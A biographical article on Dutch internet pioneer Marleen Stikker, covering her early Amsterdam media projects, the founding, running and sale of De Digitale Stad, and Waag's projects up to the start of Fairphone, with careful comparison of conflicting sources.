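# Marleen Stikker: her career from De Digitale Stad to Waag Futurelab

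## Her start in Amsterdam's art and media scene, 1980–1993

Marleen Stikker, born in Groningen in 1962, is a Dutch internet pioneer and the director of Waag Futurelab, an Amsterdam institute where artists, designers and engineers develop and test new technology together. She co-founded it in 1994, the year De Digitale Stad (DDS, "The Digital City"), a free online community she devised, opened to the public. She still headed the institute in October 2026, according to *Amsterdamse Iconen Marleen Stikker*, Pakhuis de Zwijger's announcement of a public interview about her career.

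Stikker had hardly used the internet before 1993. She made a magazine, ran a summer festival, helped to organise a conference and staged live debates. The technology in these projects was mostly television, telephones and stand-alone computers. The dates for this work come from two short CVs, one in C3's *Marleen Stikker*, a biography from about 1996 on the site of a Budapest media centre, and the other at the top of Netkwesties' *Marleen Stikker na golf van vernieuwing weg bij Digitale Stad*, a long interview printed in 2014. Both give the same order of events, but they differ on her role at the magazine and her years at the festival.

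Stikker studied philosophy at the University of Amsterdam from 1980 to 1985 but left without finishing. According to Pakhuis de Zwijger, she wanted to change the world herself as well as philosophise about it. She has since named the novelist Robert Musil among her main influences. In Waag's *An interview with Marleen Stikker* (2014), she credited his *The Man without Qualities* with a belief in possibilities, which she took as advice to act on a vision and not accept the world as it is.

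### Squatters, pirate radio and a magazine

Much of Amsterdam's independent media in the 1980s came out of squatting. *How Amsterdam Invented the Internet* (Nevejan and Badenoch, 2014) is the fullest account. The chapter is partly a participant's history, because Caroline Nevejan took part in many of the events and later founded Waag with Stikker, but her co-author is a media historian and they worked from archives as well as memory. From the 1960s activists moved into condemned houses, many around the Nieuwmarkt, and opened workshops, shops and schools there. In the mid-1980s the authorities legalised many squats and cleared others by force, and prominent squatters moved on to cultural centres and media.

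The movement already had its own media. It published a weekly, *Bluf!*, whose editors included Nevejan and Geert Lovink, later a well-known media theorist, and pirate radio stations broadcast from the squats. Cable was a legal outlet. The city owned the network until 1995, and a variety of small broadcasters used it to reach a population of about 700,000. Lovink told Olsthoorn in *Alles viel samen met De Digitale Stad* that anyone could get on the cable, and that the local public channel operated independently of the city government. Stikker later argued for something very similar online, a public domain that belongs to its users and that neither the state nor a company runs.

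Equipment was expensive, so people bought it together. Paradiso, a former church that young people had peacefully occupied in the late 1960s, became one of the country's leading pop venues. It lent bands a sound system that none of them could have afforded. Tjebbe van Tijen, a founder of the squatters' housing agency, argued that even a short-lived "free cultural space" was worth having because others would see it and try their own version.

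Nevejan and Badenoch report that Stikker took part in two of the radio stations. The first project of her own was *Alligator*, a magazine on performance and art. She was playing with Amiga and Atari home computers at the time, and she made the magazine with the first desktop publishing programs she could get. These programs let one person lay out pages on a personal computer, work previously done by a typesetter. She told Netkwesties that this was in the early 1980s, but the 1985 date in both CVs is more likely, because desktop publishing only reached personal computers around then.

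According to her CV of about 1996, Stikker founded *Alligator* in 1985. Her 2014 CV lists her as its editor from 1985 to 1989, in an entry that also names the university. The two descriptions are compatible, but there is more support for her having founded it. She called it "my magazine" in the 2014 interview, and Nevejan and Badenoch, who had interviewed her in 2011, also write that she established it. *Alligator* gave her early practice in using a new tool to publish without a publisher. When Netkwesties later asked why she had left DDS so soon, she compared it to the magazine, which she had run for a while and then tired of.

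### Zomerfestijn and the promise of interactive television

Her next post was at Zomerfestijn, an Amsterdam summer festival of multimedia art. C3 lists her as director in 1990 and 1991, while the later CV gives 1989 to 1991. Nevejan and Badenoch also write that she organised the 1990 and 1991 festivals, so those are the safer years for the editions she was responsible for. The extra year may have been preparation. Lovink remembers working closely with her on festivals from around 1989, but he places her at De Balie by then, three years earlier than either CV does.

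The programme leaned towards machines and noise. It included Survival Research Laboratories, an American group that stages shows with large robots, and the industrial bands Test Department and Einstürzende Neubauten. Stikker also invited Van Gogh TV, a Hamburg artists' collective that wanted viewers to take part in live television broadcasts.

The collective had been trying this out at Ars Electronica, the media art festival in Linz, with shows that the satellite channel 3sat broadcast in 1989 and 1990. According to the festival's programme, *Hotel Pompino* (1990), viewers could join the second show by telephone, video-telephone, electronic mailbox or in person. The public supplied much of what happened within the artists' set-up. *Van Gogh TV's Piazza virtuale*, a book about the group, describes this as a deliberate change of role in which the members stopped making works to express themselves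 and instead built platforms on which other people could do so.

In Amsterdam the group worked with Rabotnik TV, a local television collective. Rabotnik had already built the transmitter for an unlicensed broadcast from the Germans' "media bus", according to Hochschule Mainz's *Ponton (since 1986)*. Together they tried live interactive television and picture telephony. Stikker recalled that a single black-and-white image took six seconds to load.

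In 1990, many people expected interactive television to be the next mass medium. Time Warner, British Telecom and Deutsche Telekom all ran elaborate trials that came to nothing. Van Gogh TV did not use the internet until 1994, so Stikker had seen an audience take part in a medium over ordinary telephone lines some years before the web was available for this. The slow pictures also showed how far the equipment lagged behind the idea.

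### Modems, bulletin boards and the hackers at Paradiso

Computer networks were growing at the same time, but they were hard to access. A home user needed a modem, a device that turns data into sound so that a telephone line can carry it. With early models, the caller placed the telephone receiver in a rubber cradle. Most callers dialled a bulletin board, typically one computer in somebody's home or office, where people left messages and exchanged files. Everything was text, and most users lived close enough to call at local rates.

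Internet access required a better technical connection and better personal contacts. In Amsterdam, people got access through CWI, the national research centre for mathematics and computer science, which gave outsiders accounts on its server. One account could serve a whole group, who used it to read newsgroups, the public discussion forums of the time. Political organisations did this to share information directly and get around censorship. In 1989 CWI handed its internet service to a separate foundation, NLnet, which dealt with institutions, not individuals. Nevejan and Badenoch put the number of private citizens in the Netherlands with internet access at about 300 just before DDS opened.

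Few people in Stikker's circle felt they were missing much without the internet. Lovink told Olsthoorn that he first came across it in 1989 and did not find it very interesting. The bulletin boards were the group's own space, with a livelier culture and more to do. He changed his mind about the internet only in 1992 and 1993.

He had encountered it at the Galactic Hacker Party, which Paradiso hosted in August 1989. Nevejan, who put together the venue's programme, organised the party with Patrice Riemens and the young hacker Rop Gonggrijp. Hackers from several countries appeared on a public stage before an audience that included social scientists, artists, people from industry and members of the security services. Computers linked the hall to participants in Brazil, Kenya and New Zealand. The organisers set out twenty machines for visitors, with instructions that began "Don't Panic". But some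 of the hackers worked in a separate room and would not explain what they were doing, and one visitor told an independent magazine that this made them feel illiterate.

A second event at Paradiso, in 1990, dealt with that problem more directly. The Seropositive Ball was a shadow conference for people with HIV and AIDS, whom the United States had barred from entering the country for the official one. Its network connected the hall to hospital wards and to some patients at home, and its designers replaced typed commands with buttons that people could click. According to Nevejan and Badenoch, newcomers liked it immediately, and some cried when the computers were returned. This is an organiser's recollection, but a message from one AIDS ward partly supports it. The patients there were too ill to join in, but the staff were reading the news and admiring the online art gallery. Stikker later counted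 both Paradiso events among those that prepared the ground for DDS.

### Wetware, 1991

Stikker's contribution was Wetware, a conference about hardware, software and the people attached to them. The word was already in circulation, and Bilwet, a writers' collective to which Lovink belonged, used it in its theory of media. Bilwet argued in an essay in Mediamatic's magazine in January 1992 that in the digital age a human being is no longer an individual or a subject, only the baggy wet part that hangs from the machine. The conference explored the same half-serious question of what happens to the body in an age of virtual reality.

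*The DFM-Deformulator*, from the Institute of Network Cultures, describes a program shown at Wetware that analysed the order of the characters in a sample text and then produced nonsense in roughly the same style. Its maker called it utterly useless. Lovink remembers gatherings where people took a strong interest in online networks, experimented with bulletin boards and speculated about what cyberspace might become.

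The sources differ on who ran the Wetware conference. The earlier CV calls Stikker its organiser, and only the 2014 CV calls her its director. Monoskop's *Wetware Convention*, a short entry in an online encyclopedia of the arts, names only Franz Feigl and Lovink. But Lovink himself lists Wetware among the things he and Stikker did together, so she was clearly one of the organisers.

The conference, on how people and machines fit together, took place at the Melkweg, another Amsterdam music venue. It got out of hand, which Menno Grootveld of Rabotnik TV, quoted by Monoskop, blamed on the organisers' inexperience with anything so complicated. The event ended in "merry chaos" and an unplanned house party, with video artists happily taking over the unguarded computers and projection equipment.

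### De Balie: Live Magazine and Press Now

In 1992 Stikker joined De Balie, a centre for politics and culture next door to Paradiso. Felix Rottenberg, a former chair of the young socialists, had founded it in 1982 to draw young people into the renewal of the Dutch Labour Party. De Balie had held lectures and exhibitions on technological culture since 1989. Duyvendak (1995) pointed out in *De juiste man op de juiste plek* that Rottenberg and his successor, Paul Kuypers, were on familiar terms with politicians and civil servants in The Hague. Stikker would later draw on such contacts to finance DDS.

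Her job was to devise events, the best known of which was Live Magazine, held in front of an audience. She wanted to explore how new media affected public debate, and she had the audience take part. At one event, a few hundred people put together an election manifesto within four hours. At another, the writers Anil Ramdas and Stephan Sanders held a conversation by computer chat while the public printed it out live. Hack-Tic, the group around Gonggrijp that had published a hackers' magazine of the same name since 1989, came once to demonstrate the internet.

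At Zomerfestijn, she had seen viewers respond to a broadcast. The election experiment was a harder test because the audience had to produce a text. It suggested that a crowd could draft a programme in an evening if somebody gave it a format and a deadline, though this falls far short of influencing a council or a party.

The tools for such work were getting cheaper. In January 1993 Paradiso held the first Next 5 Minutes, a conference on "tactical television", meaning the use of camcorders and other affordable equipment to spread news outside the established channels. Lovink remembers the internet as a full part of the event, alongside cable and video, but Nevejan and Badenoch write that the organisers mostly ignored it, apart from a session by Hack-Tic. Their account is probably more accurate, because Nevejan was one of the organisers and the conference's published theme was television.

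The war in Yugoslavia gave Stikker a practical reason to go online. Working from De Balie with Chris Keulemans and Adrienne van Heeteren, she helped set up Press Now, a campaign to support independent Yugoslav newspapers and broadcasters. Lovink dates this to 1992, but *Press Now*, a history by the International Institute of Social History (IISH) in Amsterdam, gives 6 May 1993. The IISH history is the better source, although the contacts behind the campaign may well go back to 1992. The campaign was also a wider effort than Stikker's account implies. The Dutch journalists' union and a peace group in Nijmegen were pursuing the same plan, and IISH's *Deelnemende organisaties / Participating organisations* (2006) lists Paradiso, the newspaper *Het Parool* and Rabotnik TV among the participants.

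Press Now provided material help, and once had a Belgian magazine send several tons of paper to a publication in Tuzla. It also needed news from the region faster than the post could bring it, and soon began using newsgroups, bulletin boards and email. It connected through Antenna, a network that the activist Michael Polman had started in Nijmegen in 1986 to link grassroots organisations around the world. Stikker's first email address was Press Now's address at Antenna. If the campaign did not exist under that name before May 1993, she got that address no more than about eight months before DDS opened.

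In spring 1993 Hack-Tic was changing direction, because a law that took effect on 1 March had made it a crime to break into a computer. In May the group started XS4ALL, an internet provider that anyone could join for 75 guilders every three months. XS4ALL got 500 subscribers on its first day, as many as the group had hoped for in the first month.

Stikker soon had a Hack-Tic account as well. She told Netkwesties she was fascinated that her computer did things without her touching it, as strangers sent requests to chat and she wandered from one machine to the next. Until then she had thought of computers as rather antisocial. Very few women were online. One of the first people to ask her for a chat was called Warna, and she was pleased to have found another woman, but Warna turned out to be a male journalist at the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*.

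The hackers considered Stikker a "newbie". She placed herself in a third generation of users, after the scientists who had built the network and the hackers who had broken into it. That summer she took manuals on Unix and the internet protocols on holiday and taught herself the commands, but she did not believe that the people who came after her would take the trouble to learn them.

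## De Digitale Stad: how it was built, run and lost

In the summer of 1993, Stikker had taught herself Unix, which ran on many of the computers that made up the internet. Users saw only a prompt and had to type the right command to do anything. She told Netkwesties that this was too much for anyone who was not a nerd. So she put together a design team, called Cityplan, to give the internet an interface that people could use without learning the commands.

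In August 1993 Stikker went looking for technical help at Hacking at the End of the Universe, a hackers' camp. According to Boumans (2019), in *De Digitale Stad*, the plan grew out of conversations there with Gonggrijp and Felipe Rodriquez, the founders of XS4ALL. Stikker remembered it differently in an email interview printed in Lovink (2009), *Dynamics of Critical Internet Culture (1994-2001)*. She said that the people running the camp were far too busy, and that she talked instead to a system operator from the supermarket chain Albert Heijn but then lost touch with him. Two artists, Paul Perry and David Garcia, finally pushed her to just start.

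Most of the team already knew Stikker from earlier projects. Gonggrijp, Rodriquez and Lovink joined, along with several designers, the founders of a usability laboratory and the activist Joost Flint, who later owned what was left of the project. *About the project*, a hart.amsterdam page on the Amsterdam Museum's DDS research, describes the founders as a fluid group of ten to fifteen people.

Garcia suggested calling it "The Invisible City", after Italo Calvino's novel, and Stikker changed "Invisible" to "Digital". She thought the American freenets focused too much on government information, and she wanted the variety of a real town, with companies and institutions but also private houses and secret alleys. The city metaphor also helped the engineers, up to a point. Rodriquez told Lovink that a post office translated easily into email and a café into a chat room, but he wondered how anyone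 would translate a park.

According to Rustema's thesis, *The Rise and Fall of DDS* (2001), the designers kept explicit references to Amsterdam out of the interface so that people could think freely about the city they would like. The thesis is the most detailed history of the project, but Rustema was hardly neutral, since he had chaired the users' association that tried to take over DDS at the end. Van den Besselaar, in *Electronic Infrastructures And Social Networks*, calls DDS a grassroots initiative. Rustema disagrees, because the founders worked out the concept before they recruited Amsterdam's civic groups to fill it. Rustema's version fits Stikker's own account better.

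### Paying for it

Stikker used Kuypers's contacts to take the proposal to the city of Amsterdam and the ministries of the Interior and Economic Affairs that same August. She had nothing to show them, but Reineke van Meerten, who managed the city's scheme for promoting computer networks, saw the potential and took the risk of putting the plan forward. Rustema's archive list in *DDS documentation* dates her project proposal to 27 September 1993.

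Accounts of the funding differ. When Netkwesties suggested to Stikker that the city had paid 100,000 guilders at the start and another 100,000 after the municipal elections, she did not object, but her own figure was a "few hundred thousand". Rustema gives a combined grant of 600,000 guilders (about €270,000) from the city and the two ministries, a figure he took from an earlier academic study. Netkwesties' twentieth-anniversary overview, *De Digitale Stad koos creatie door de gemeenschap*, also gives 600,000, but may have taken it from Rustema's thesis, which it lists as background reading. The figures are compatible if the city paid 200,000 and the ministries paid the rest. For the total, 600,000 is the better-supported figure. The anniversary overview also gives budgets of 450,000 guilders for the first year and 800,000 for the second.

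The officials were paying for an experiment in local democracy. Turnout in Amsterdam was low, the city had a reputation for not listening, and it was already trying televised interviews with councillors and consultation by teletext. Lovink told Olsthoorn that Stikker used the political argument very well to get the money, and that this was somewhat opportunistic. Flint was blunter in 1995, saying in Lovink's *Creating a Virtual Public* that the gap between citizens and local government was the only argument that had persuaded anyone to pay. If the founders had argued that everybody would benefit from getting to know the internet, he said, they would still have been discussing it.

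### A visit in January 1994

DDS opened on Saturday 15 January 1994. The alderman Frank de Grave performed the ceremony, and local television showed a live online chat. The organisers had planned to run DDS for about ten weeks. Their announcement, preserved in the Fun_People Archive's *THE DIGITAL CITY (DE DIGITALE STAD)* (1994), promised free access apart from the cost of the telephone call. It listed twelve modems on loan from a manufacturer and a server with 4.8 gigabytes of disk space. Later accounts mention about twenty telephone lines. Either number was far too few, and Rustema recalls that on an ordinary evening at best one call in twenty or thirty got through.

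Callers who did get through saw a text menu of buildings. The post office handled email, the library had the public library's catalogue, and the town hall had information on local politics. The central station linked to the rest of the internet, and option nine on the main menu led to an election centre. At the newsstand, the small weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* took up as much room as the archive of the national daily *NRC Handelsblad*. Rustema saw this as deliberate, since it let a small organisation look as big as a large one on the screen.

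DDS ran on Freeport, the software of the American freenets, which the team had translated and modified. Residents held discussions in newsgroups. At the start there were only about ten, each with a professional moderator, and none was about DDS itself. The organisers added one when residents' complaints and suggestions began to overwhelm the technology group.

De Digitale Stad had public terminals for people without a computer, in places such as the town hall, the library, De Balie's café and even an old people's home. In *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn take the terminal in the old people's home as a sign of the founders' ideal of access for all. In practice, most terminals were out of order or missing. An evaluation for the city council concluded from the case of the old people's home that a terminal also needed a social network around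 it.

### Elections and municipal data

The team put every party's election programme online from WordPerfect files on floppy disks, which Stikker remembers as hellish work. There were webcam interviews, and politicians came to a studio to chat with residents. She considers the political side a brilliant success. Rustema and Lovink both write that the politicians never really turned up, though Rustema is talking about the newsgroups, where no politician joined in despite repeated invitations. Politicians would come to scheduled, hosted events, but they did not stay for open discussion.

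The residents argued without them, often in places where nobody had planned a debate. They debated whether Amsterdam should elect its mayor in an unmoderated area. The liveliest argument in the racism group began when somebody announced a vote for an extreme-right party. Someone also posted the Horst Wessel song, the Nazi anthem, in a group on the multicultural society, which, according to Stikker, led to the first police complaint about discrimination on the internet.

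Opening up the city's data was a more solid achievement. Stikker's group, which called itself the Data Liberation Front, got the city to open BISA, an administrative information system that only officials and politicians had been able to use, and PIGA, a system for municipal press officers. The group also installed a connector in the town hall that turned every internal email address into an internet address overnight. Stikker said in 2014 that Amsterdam's data had never been as good since, because DDS had the raw files and the public now got PDFs. As an example of how the data was used, she said that squatters at a building called De Omval had worked through the documents and taken them to the politicians.

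Few residents did anything similar. In a survey that spring, at least half said they never looked at party, council or district information. A year later, Flint conceded that communication with politicians had failed in the first months, but said nobody had thought it a disaster.

### Squares, houses and the Metro

The experiment was so popular that the organisers kept it going, and on 5 August 1994 they turned it into a foundation. Rustema gives this date and includes extracts from the foundation's statutes. Waag says 1995, which is probably a mistake. A first web version, DDS 2.0, followed on 15 October 1994, and DDS 3.0 replaced it in June 1995.

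DDS 3.0 is the version most people remember. It had a clickable map with 33 squares, each devoted to a theme such as film, the environment or gay and lesbian life. Residents' homepages were small houses between the squares. If an owner neglected a house for three months, another resident could squat it. DDS 3.0 also had a cemetery for commemorating the dead online.

In the graphical version, residents could no longer see who else was online, the newsgroups were not part of the web pages, and chat needed better equipment than many people had. Rustema thinks the design drove people underground. One place they went was the Metro, a text-only world that the system operator, Michaël van Eeden, had installed alongside the first version of DDS. Its users could build new rooms by describing them, and it soon had about 2,000 regulars. They also organised offline gatherings, and one DDS employee recalled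 a station platform in Groningen, 200 kilometres away, crowded with people wearing "DDS Metro Meeting" badges.

### How many residents, and who they were

The published figures for DDS are a muddle, partly because they count different things.

| Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First six weeks, 1994 | More than 10,000 registered users | Boumans |
| First half-year, 1994 | 100,000 users | Waag |
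| 1994 | 10,000 users, 2,000 visits a day | Dennis Beckers's 1998 thesis, cited by Rustema |
| 1996 | 48,000 users, 10,000 visits a day | Beckers, cited by Rustema |
| Early 2000 | 160,000 accounts, the highest total | Lovink |
| At its peak | "A few hundred thousand" at the same time | Stikker, to Netkwesties |

Beckers's numbers are the most useful, because he studied the users systematically and other counts from the time agree with his. Lovink, for instance, wrote of 20,000 inhabitants in 1995. Waag's 100,000 is ten times too high for registered users in 1994, though it might be a count of visits. Stikker's estimate cannot be right either, because it is higher than the number of accounts DDS had at its largest, and many of those were hardly used. She admitted that the organisers had never managed to work out the figure. Lovink later guessed that 20,000 to 50,000 people were active for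 any length of time.

In spring 1994 the researcher Kees Schalken surveyed 1,200 residents of De Digitale Stad. Ninety per cent were men, 60 per cent were under thirty and 55 per cent lived outside Amsterdam. Most had come for email and the internet, while 12 per cent had come for political information and 15 per cent for discussion. Eighty per cent said they had never had contact with another resident.

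That last figure doesn't fit the way people remember DDS, as a community. The survey was early and online, so it may not have captured everyone equally well, but that hardly explains a figure as high as four residents in five. Lovink more accurately described DDS as a facilitator for communities. By 1996, when Beckers did his survey, the share of women had risen to 16 per cent and the share of Amsterdammers had fallen to 22 per cent. Many residents were students elsewhere in the country who already had internet access at university and used DDS for private email.

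### What DDS was first at

Online communities existed before DDS, both in the Netherlands and abroad. The Cleveland Freenet dated from 1984, and Boumans counts more than 1,400 Dutch bulletin boards in the early 1990s. Waag has therefore been wrong to call DDS the first online internet community, and Waag's *DDS part of the Amsterdam Museum* (2014) is wrong to call it the first in the country. The 2014 text also says that no virtual city existed anywhere before DDS. HCC!Hobbynet was already connecting private individuals in 1991, and Knoware in Utrecht, the Internet Access Foundation in Groningen and XS4ALL followed before DDS opened.

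Those services sold subscriptions. DDS was the first in the Netherlands to give the general public access to the internet without one, and it seems to have been the first freenet to present itself as a city with residents. Residents could send email worldwide and explore parts of the internet through the menus, but DDS only briefly offered them a full connection of their own.

### The mayor and the deal with XS4ALL

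Stikker became known as the mayor of DDS. She had not been elected, but according to Netkwesties she had enough authority that nobody disputed the title. DDS and XS4ALL put their servers and modems side by side in a building on the Prins Hendrikkade, where at first the door did not lock. For the first few weeks Stikker and Rodriquez guarded the equipment together at night, and she slept on a small bed on top of a bank of modems.

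The two organisations also shared a helpdesk, and DDS paid part of the XS4ALL salaries. XS4ALL had a commercial reason to help, since it hoped that people would try the internet at DDS and then buy a subscription. It therefore would not tolerate DDS giving away full access. Stikker told Netkwesties that she had made a mistake here by not being businesslike enough, and that she should have negotiated a different deal or found another supplier.

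Another supplier might not have helped. Surfnet, the universities' network, was the obvious candidate, but Lovink told Olsthoorn that it did not want to talk. Lovink never saw the lack of full access as a problem, since for him the point was the local community. Stikker added that in 1994 there was no business model for free access. But the public went on to pay for access, and XS4ALL's founders sold their company to the telecoms firm KPN in 1998.

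Residents asked for a say in how DDS was run, and some wanted to elect its management. The foundation's board included no users or employees. Flint compared DDS to a newspaper or a library, which people use without claiming to own it, and was annoyed when a small group contested control of a free service.

In a 2001 interview with Lovink, Stikker replied that it was a pity the original design had not included a democratic organisation, but she had been swamped with finding money and facilities, and DDS had to support itself after nine months. She also defended the choice, saying that she believed in authorship, saw DDS as a cultural project, and had little enthusiasm for elections among users who were so unrepresentative of society. In his book, Lovink blamed the founders, himself included, for failing to think through ownership, but in 2014 he told Olsthoorn that Stikker had been right and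 that building a new political system was too much to ask.

DDS may not have needed a parliament, but a few seats for users on the board could have made it harder to sell the platform without asking them.

### Her departure and the end of the city

Stikker had largely withdrawn from DDS by 1995. Her CV lists her as mayor until 1997, but Rustema and Lovink both date her withdrawal to around 1995, when she and Nevejan were setting up Waag. She told Netkwesties that building Waag had become more exciting, that DDS could manage without her and that Flint was taking over as leader.

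It did not last long, and Netkwesties has criticised Stikker for leaving DDS so soon. In its overview, it argues that the founders and the city could have put DDS on a sound financial and organisational footing in 1995, possibly together with Waag. Stikker answered that Waag had no subsidy itself in its first years and that DDS did not need one then. Lovink agrees with her about the money and says that Waag and DDS were not really related projects. Stikker has also called Waag, in a sense, the continuation of DDS. Netkwesties replied that this was true for her and her colleagues but not for the residents she left behind, which seems fair. She does regret that DDS never became a lasting structure.

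Flint kept DDS going by building websites for public bodies, including the European Parliament. By 1998 it had 25 employees. But the city of Amsterdam had moved to its own site, and from 1997 cheap and then free providers offered everybody the same services. The state and the European Union declined to fund DDS. Waag says that DDS ended in 2001 because the municipal subsidy stopped. This is misleading, because regular public funding had ended after the first year.

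In December 1999 residents learned that DDS would become a company. The board handed ownership to Flint and a partner, Chris Göbel, who split it into four businesses under a holding company. Management argued that a foundation could not attract the capital it needed to compete. Nobody had consulted the residents, and Rustema remembers the audience falling silent when the sale was announced at a birthday party in early 2000.

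The investors did not come, and the company for the public part of the city closed late that year. The hosting business went to the British firm Energis. Several hundred users formed an association to rescue the public part, but the talks stalled over who could use the name dds.nl, which was the new owners' main asset. Flint later said the sales had been just enough to avoid bankruptcy. The free services closed on 1 August 2001, leaving an ordinary internet provider that expected 5,000 to 10,000 paying customers.

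Stikker said that year that the name should never have been privatised. She later acknowledged that she had not been following the process, and Lovink had moved to Australia. By 2014 Lovink took a milder view. He considered DDS a pioneer and did not see it as a defeat that people had since found their own way online. Some of them carried on as volunteers under the name De echte Digitale Stad ("The Real Digital City"), which Waag hosted for a time.

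### Digging it up again

One user, Zenon Panoussis, downloaded 6,248 homepages in spring 2001, before the free services went offline. A more systematic search began ten years later, when former participants and the Amsterdam Museum started looking for old hardware, code and files. The museum added the results to its permanent collection in October 2014. A second project, The Digital City Revives, continued the work from 2016 and won a Digital Preservation Award. *Archaeology of the Amsterdam digital city* (2017) notes that there was no established method for this kind of excavation.

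In May 2023 UNESCO added DDS to the international register of Memory of the World, its list of documents and archives of global importance. Waag's *UNESCO names De Digitale Stad as Memory of the World* and the Nieuwe Instituut's *UNESCO appoints The Digital City as Memory of the World* (2023) both report this and call DDS the first digital-born heritage on the list. That is true only of the international register, because the KB National Library of the Netherlands already had a collection of XS4ALL homepages on the Dutch national register, which opened in 2022. Waag, the Amsterdam Museum and the University of Amsterdam now look after the DDS archive together, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch digital city from 1994 is part of Unesco’s memory list*.

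## Waag: from media lab to Futurelab

A few months after DDS began, Stikker started planning a permanent home for the hackers, artists and media people it had brought together. Caroline Nevejan worked with much the same crowd at Paradiso. In Waag's *Don’t take the world as it is*, a magazine text for the organisation's fifteenth anniversary in 2009, Stikker called herself and Nevejan a very good combination. Stikker had come from the theatre and was curious about how technology influenced expression, while Nevejan was becoming concerned with social issues.

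### A lab that was also a society

Stikker and Nevejan began working together in the first half of 1994 to set up a media lab. Bert Mulder, an Apple pioneer at the broadcaster Veronica who had also helped design DDS, took on a survey for it. Stikker has said that she and Nevejan set up Waag with Mulder, but Waag names only the two women as founders.

An open call for a new use of the old weigh house on the Nieuwmarkt sped things up. Stikker recalled in Waag's *What was it like?* that somebody asked her to submit a proposal on behalf of DDS, and that she immediately thought the building would suit a media lab. She and Nevejan drew up the plan for a Society for Old and New Media in October 1994, and the foundation was established on 1 December. In June 1995 they learned they had won the building. After a year of renovation, it opened on 21 June 1996.

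This is why some sources give 1994 as Waag's founding year and others 1996. The organisation was founded in 1994 and moved in 1996 into the Waag building, from which it eventually took its name.

The team started work before the builders had finished. In the year and a half before the opening, it worked on the third Doors of Perception, a design conference whose theme that year was ecological design, and made the exhibition *Orbis Pictus* with Tjebbe van Tijen. Lovink and Patrice Riemens were there from the start, and so was Michaël van Eeden, who had installed the Metro at DDS. Interns from an art school designed the first website.

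The founders based Waag partly on the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Stikker did not specify what they copied, but said they wanted theirs to be different, a "sociable lab" in the public sphere with the community involved in its work. They chose the word "society" because the lab was to be part of society. "Old media", a slightly odd label, meant events, gatherings and other real-life situations. Stikker had spent years staging these and did not want to give them up for cyberspace.

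Waag's building is a fifteenth-century city gate that later housed several craft guilds, including the surgeons' guild, which held public dissections in an anatomical theatre there. In its policy plan for 2025 to 2028, *Beleidsplan 2025* (2024), Waag compares its own examination of technology to those dissections.

### Two tables

The Reading Table for Old and New Media was the lab's first well-known product. Many Dutch cafés have a reading table, a large shared table with the day's papers. The one in the Waag building's café had newspapers, magazines and specially designed interfaces for the internet, so customers could go online without owning a computer or a modem. Children had their own section.

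A café has staff to notice when something breaks and other customers to ask for help, so the Reading Table looks like a better answer than the neglected public terminals of DDS.

The table won the Rotterdam Design Prize, whose jury was "enchanted" by the user-friendly design and the atmosphere of the café. Stikker and the anniversary magazine, both Waag sources, date the prize to 1997. Stikker mentioned the prize to Netkwesties straight after the year 1996, but Waag developed the table in that year, so 1997 is the better date for the prize.

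People kept asking for another table, and Waag tried to turn it into a business, as Stikker recounted in the Netkwesties interview *De Waag opbouwen vond ik toen weer spannender*. Simon Cavendish of the internet provider Euronet invested in a new company, Natural Objects BV. A manager came from Apple, and members of Waag's design team joined the company, but it failed within about a year. The anniversary magazine says it came too early, because there was not yet much demand for public internet access in the late 1990s. Stikker told Netkwesties that even a million in the bank does not guarantee success. In her view, production needs a different kind of organisation from building a prototype, and Waag had stood too far away from the company.

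The second table did better. A local retirement home wanted an internet connection for its residents, but when Waag's staff talked to the residents, they found that loneliness was the more pressing problem. With the residents' help, they designed the story table, a kind of jukebox that played historical sound and film fragments. Users could also add recordings of their own stories. The fragments gave people who shared a living room something to talk about.

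About 75 story tables were in use around the Netherlands at the end of 2009. Stikker later told Netkwesties that the table had stood in more than 100 care homes. The two figures are compatible if hers includes homes that no longer had one. This time Waag used Multimediatafels BV, a subsidiary of a company it already worked with, to make and sell the tables. The tables brought in just about as much as the investors had put in, but Stikker said the aim was to offer ideas to society at a feasible price, not to make a profit.

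### Cables, maps and a mobile game

Waag was also an internet provider of sorts. Until 2001 the building relied on a 2-megabit connection from the basement. That year the national GigaPort project extended the fast fibre network of universities and industry to two arts organisations, Waag and V2_ in Rotterdam. Waag's *From baseband modem to gigabit* describes how the cable came through a trench in the Nieuwmarkt. Surfnet, which according to Lovink had not wanted to talk to DDS, now supplied Waag's connection.

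Paradiso and De Balie moved their servers into the Waag building, and Waag also hosted activist sites such as Indymedia. Commercial providers charged per gigabyte of traffic, but Waag paid Surfnet a flat rate, so an arts venue could put a video online without worrying about the bill if the video suddenly became popular. Around 2003 to 2005, Waag used a substantial subsidy and help from XS4ALL to build a fibre ring linking venues including the Melkweg and the Concertgebouw.

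In 2007 Waag and its partners wanted to send an opera from the Holland Festival overseas in 4K, four times the resolution of high-definition video. The Japanese technicians' cameras could not handle the stage lighting at the first venue. The second venue had no fibre, and the cable route ran through a cruise terminal that was officially customs territory. They laid the cable anyway, and Waag calls the result the first 4K livestream across the Atlantic.

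Other projects took the internet into the streets. For *Amsterdam RealTime* in 2002, residents carried handheld computers with GPS for a week while their routes appeared on a public screen. Some changed their routes because they knew others were watching. In 2005 secondary-school pupils played *Frequency 1550*, a history game in which they walked through the city with phones, made videos at particular spots and tried to take points from rival teams. In 2007 Waag opened a fablab, a workshop where the public can make things with computer-controlled machines. It was in Pakhuis de Zwijger, a converted warehouse, because Waag had outgrown its castle.

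Stikker rarely ran such projects herself for long. She told Netkwesties that her strength was providing a setting for exploring unknown territory, and that she let go of initiatives once they were running well. At the time she was most enthusiastic about do-it-yourself biotechnology, for which Pieter van Boheemen ran a laboratory in the Waag building. She had no plans to leave Waag.

### Fairphone

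Bas van Abel of Waag's Open Design Lab was the driving force behind Fairphone, the best-known company to come out of Waag, though people sometimes credit it to Stikker. According to the policy plan, the project began when the lab's researchers unscrewed a smartphone and wondered whether somebody could design a fairer and more sustainable one.

The Waag foundation started with research and a campaign about working conditions in phone factories and the minerals in phones, some of which fund armed conflict. It did not at first intend to build a phone. DOEN, a Dutch charitable foundation, contributed to the development, as did the development organisation NCDO, KPN and Rabobank. The researchers also asked companies along the supply chain whether they would change their production. Many said they wanted to, especially their corporate social responsibility departments, but the chain was too complex,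 the scale was too large, and the companies feared losing their customers' trust.

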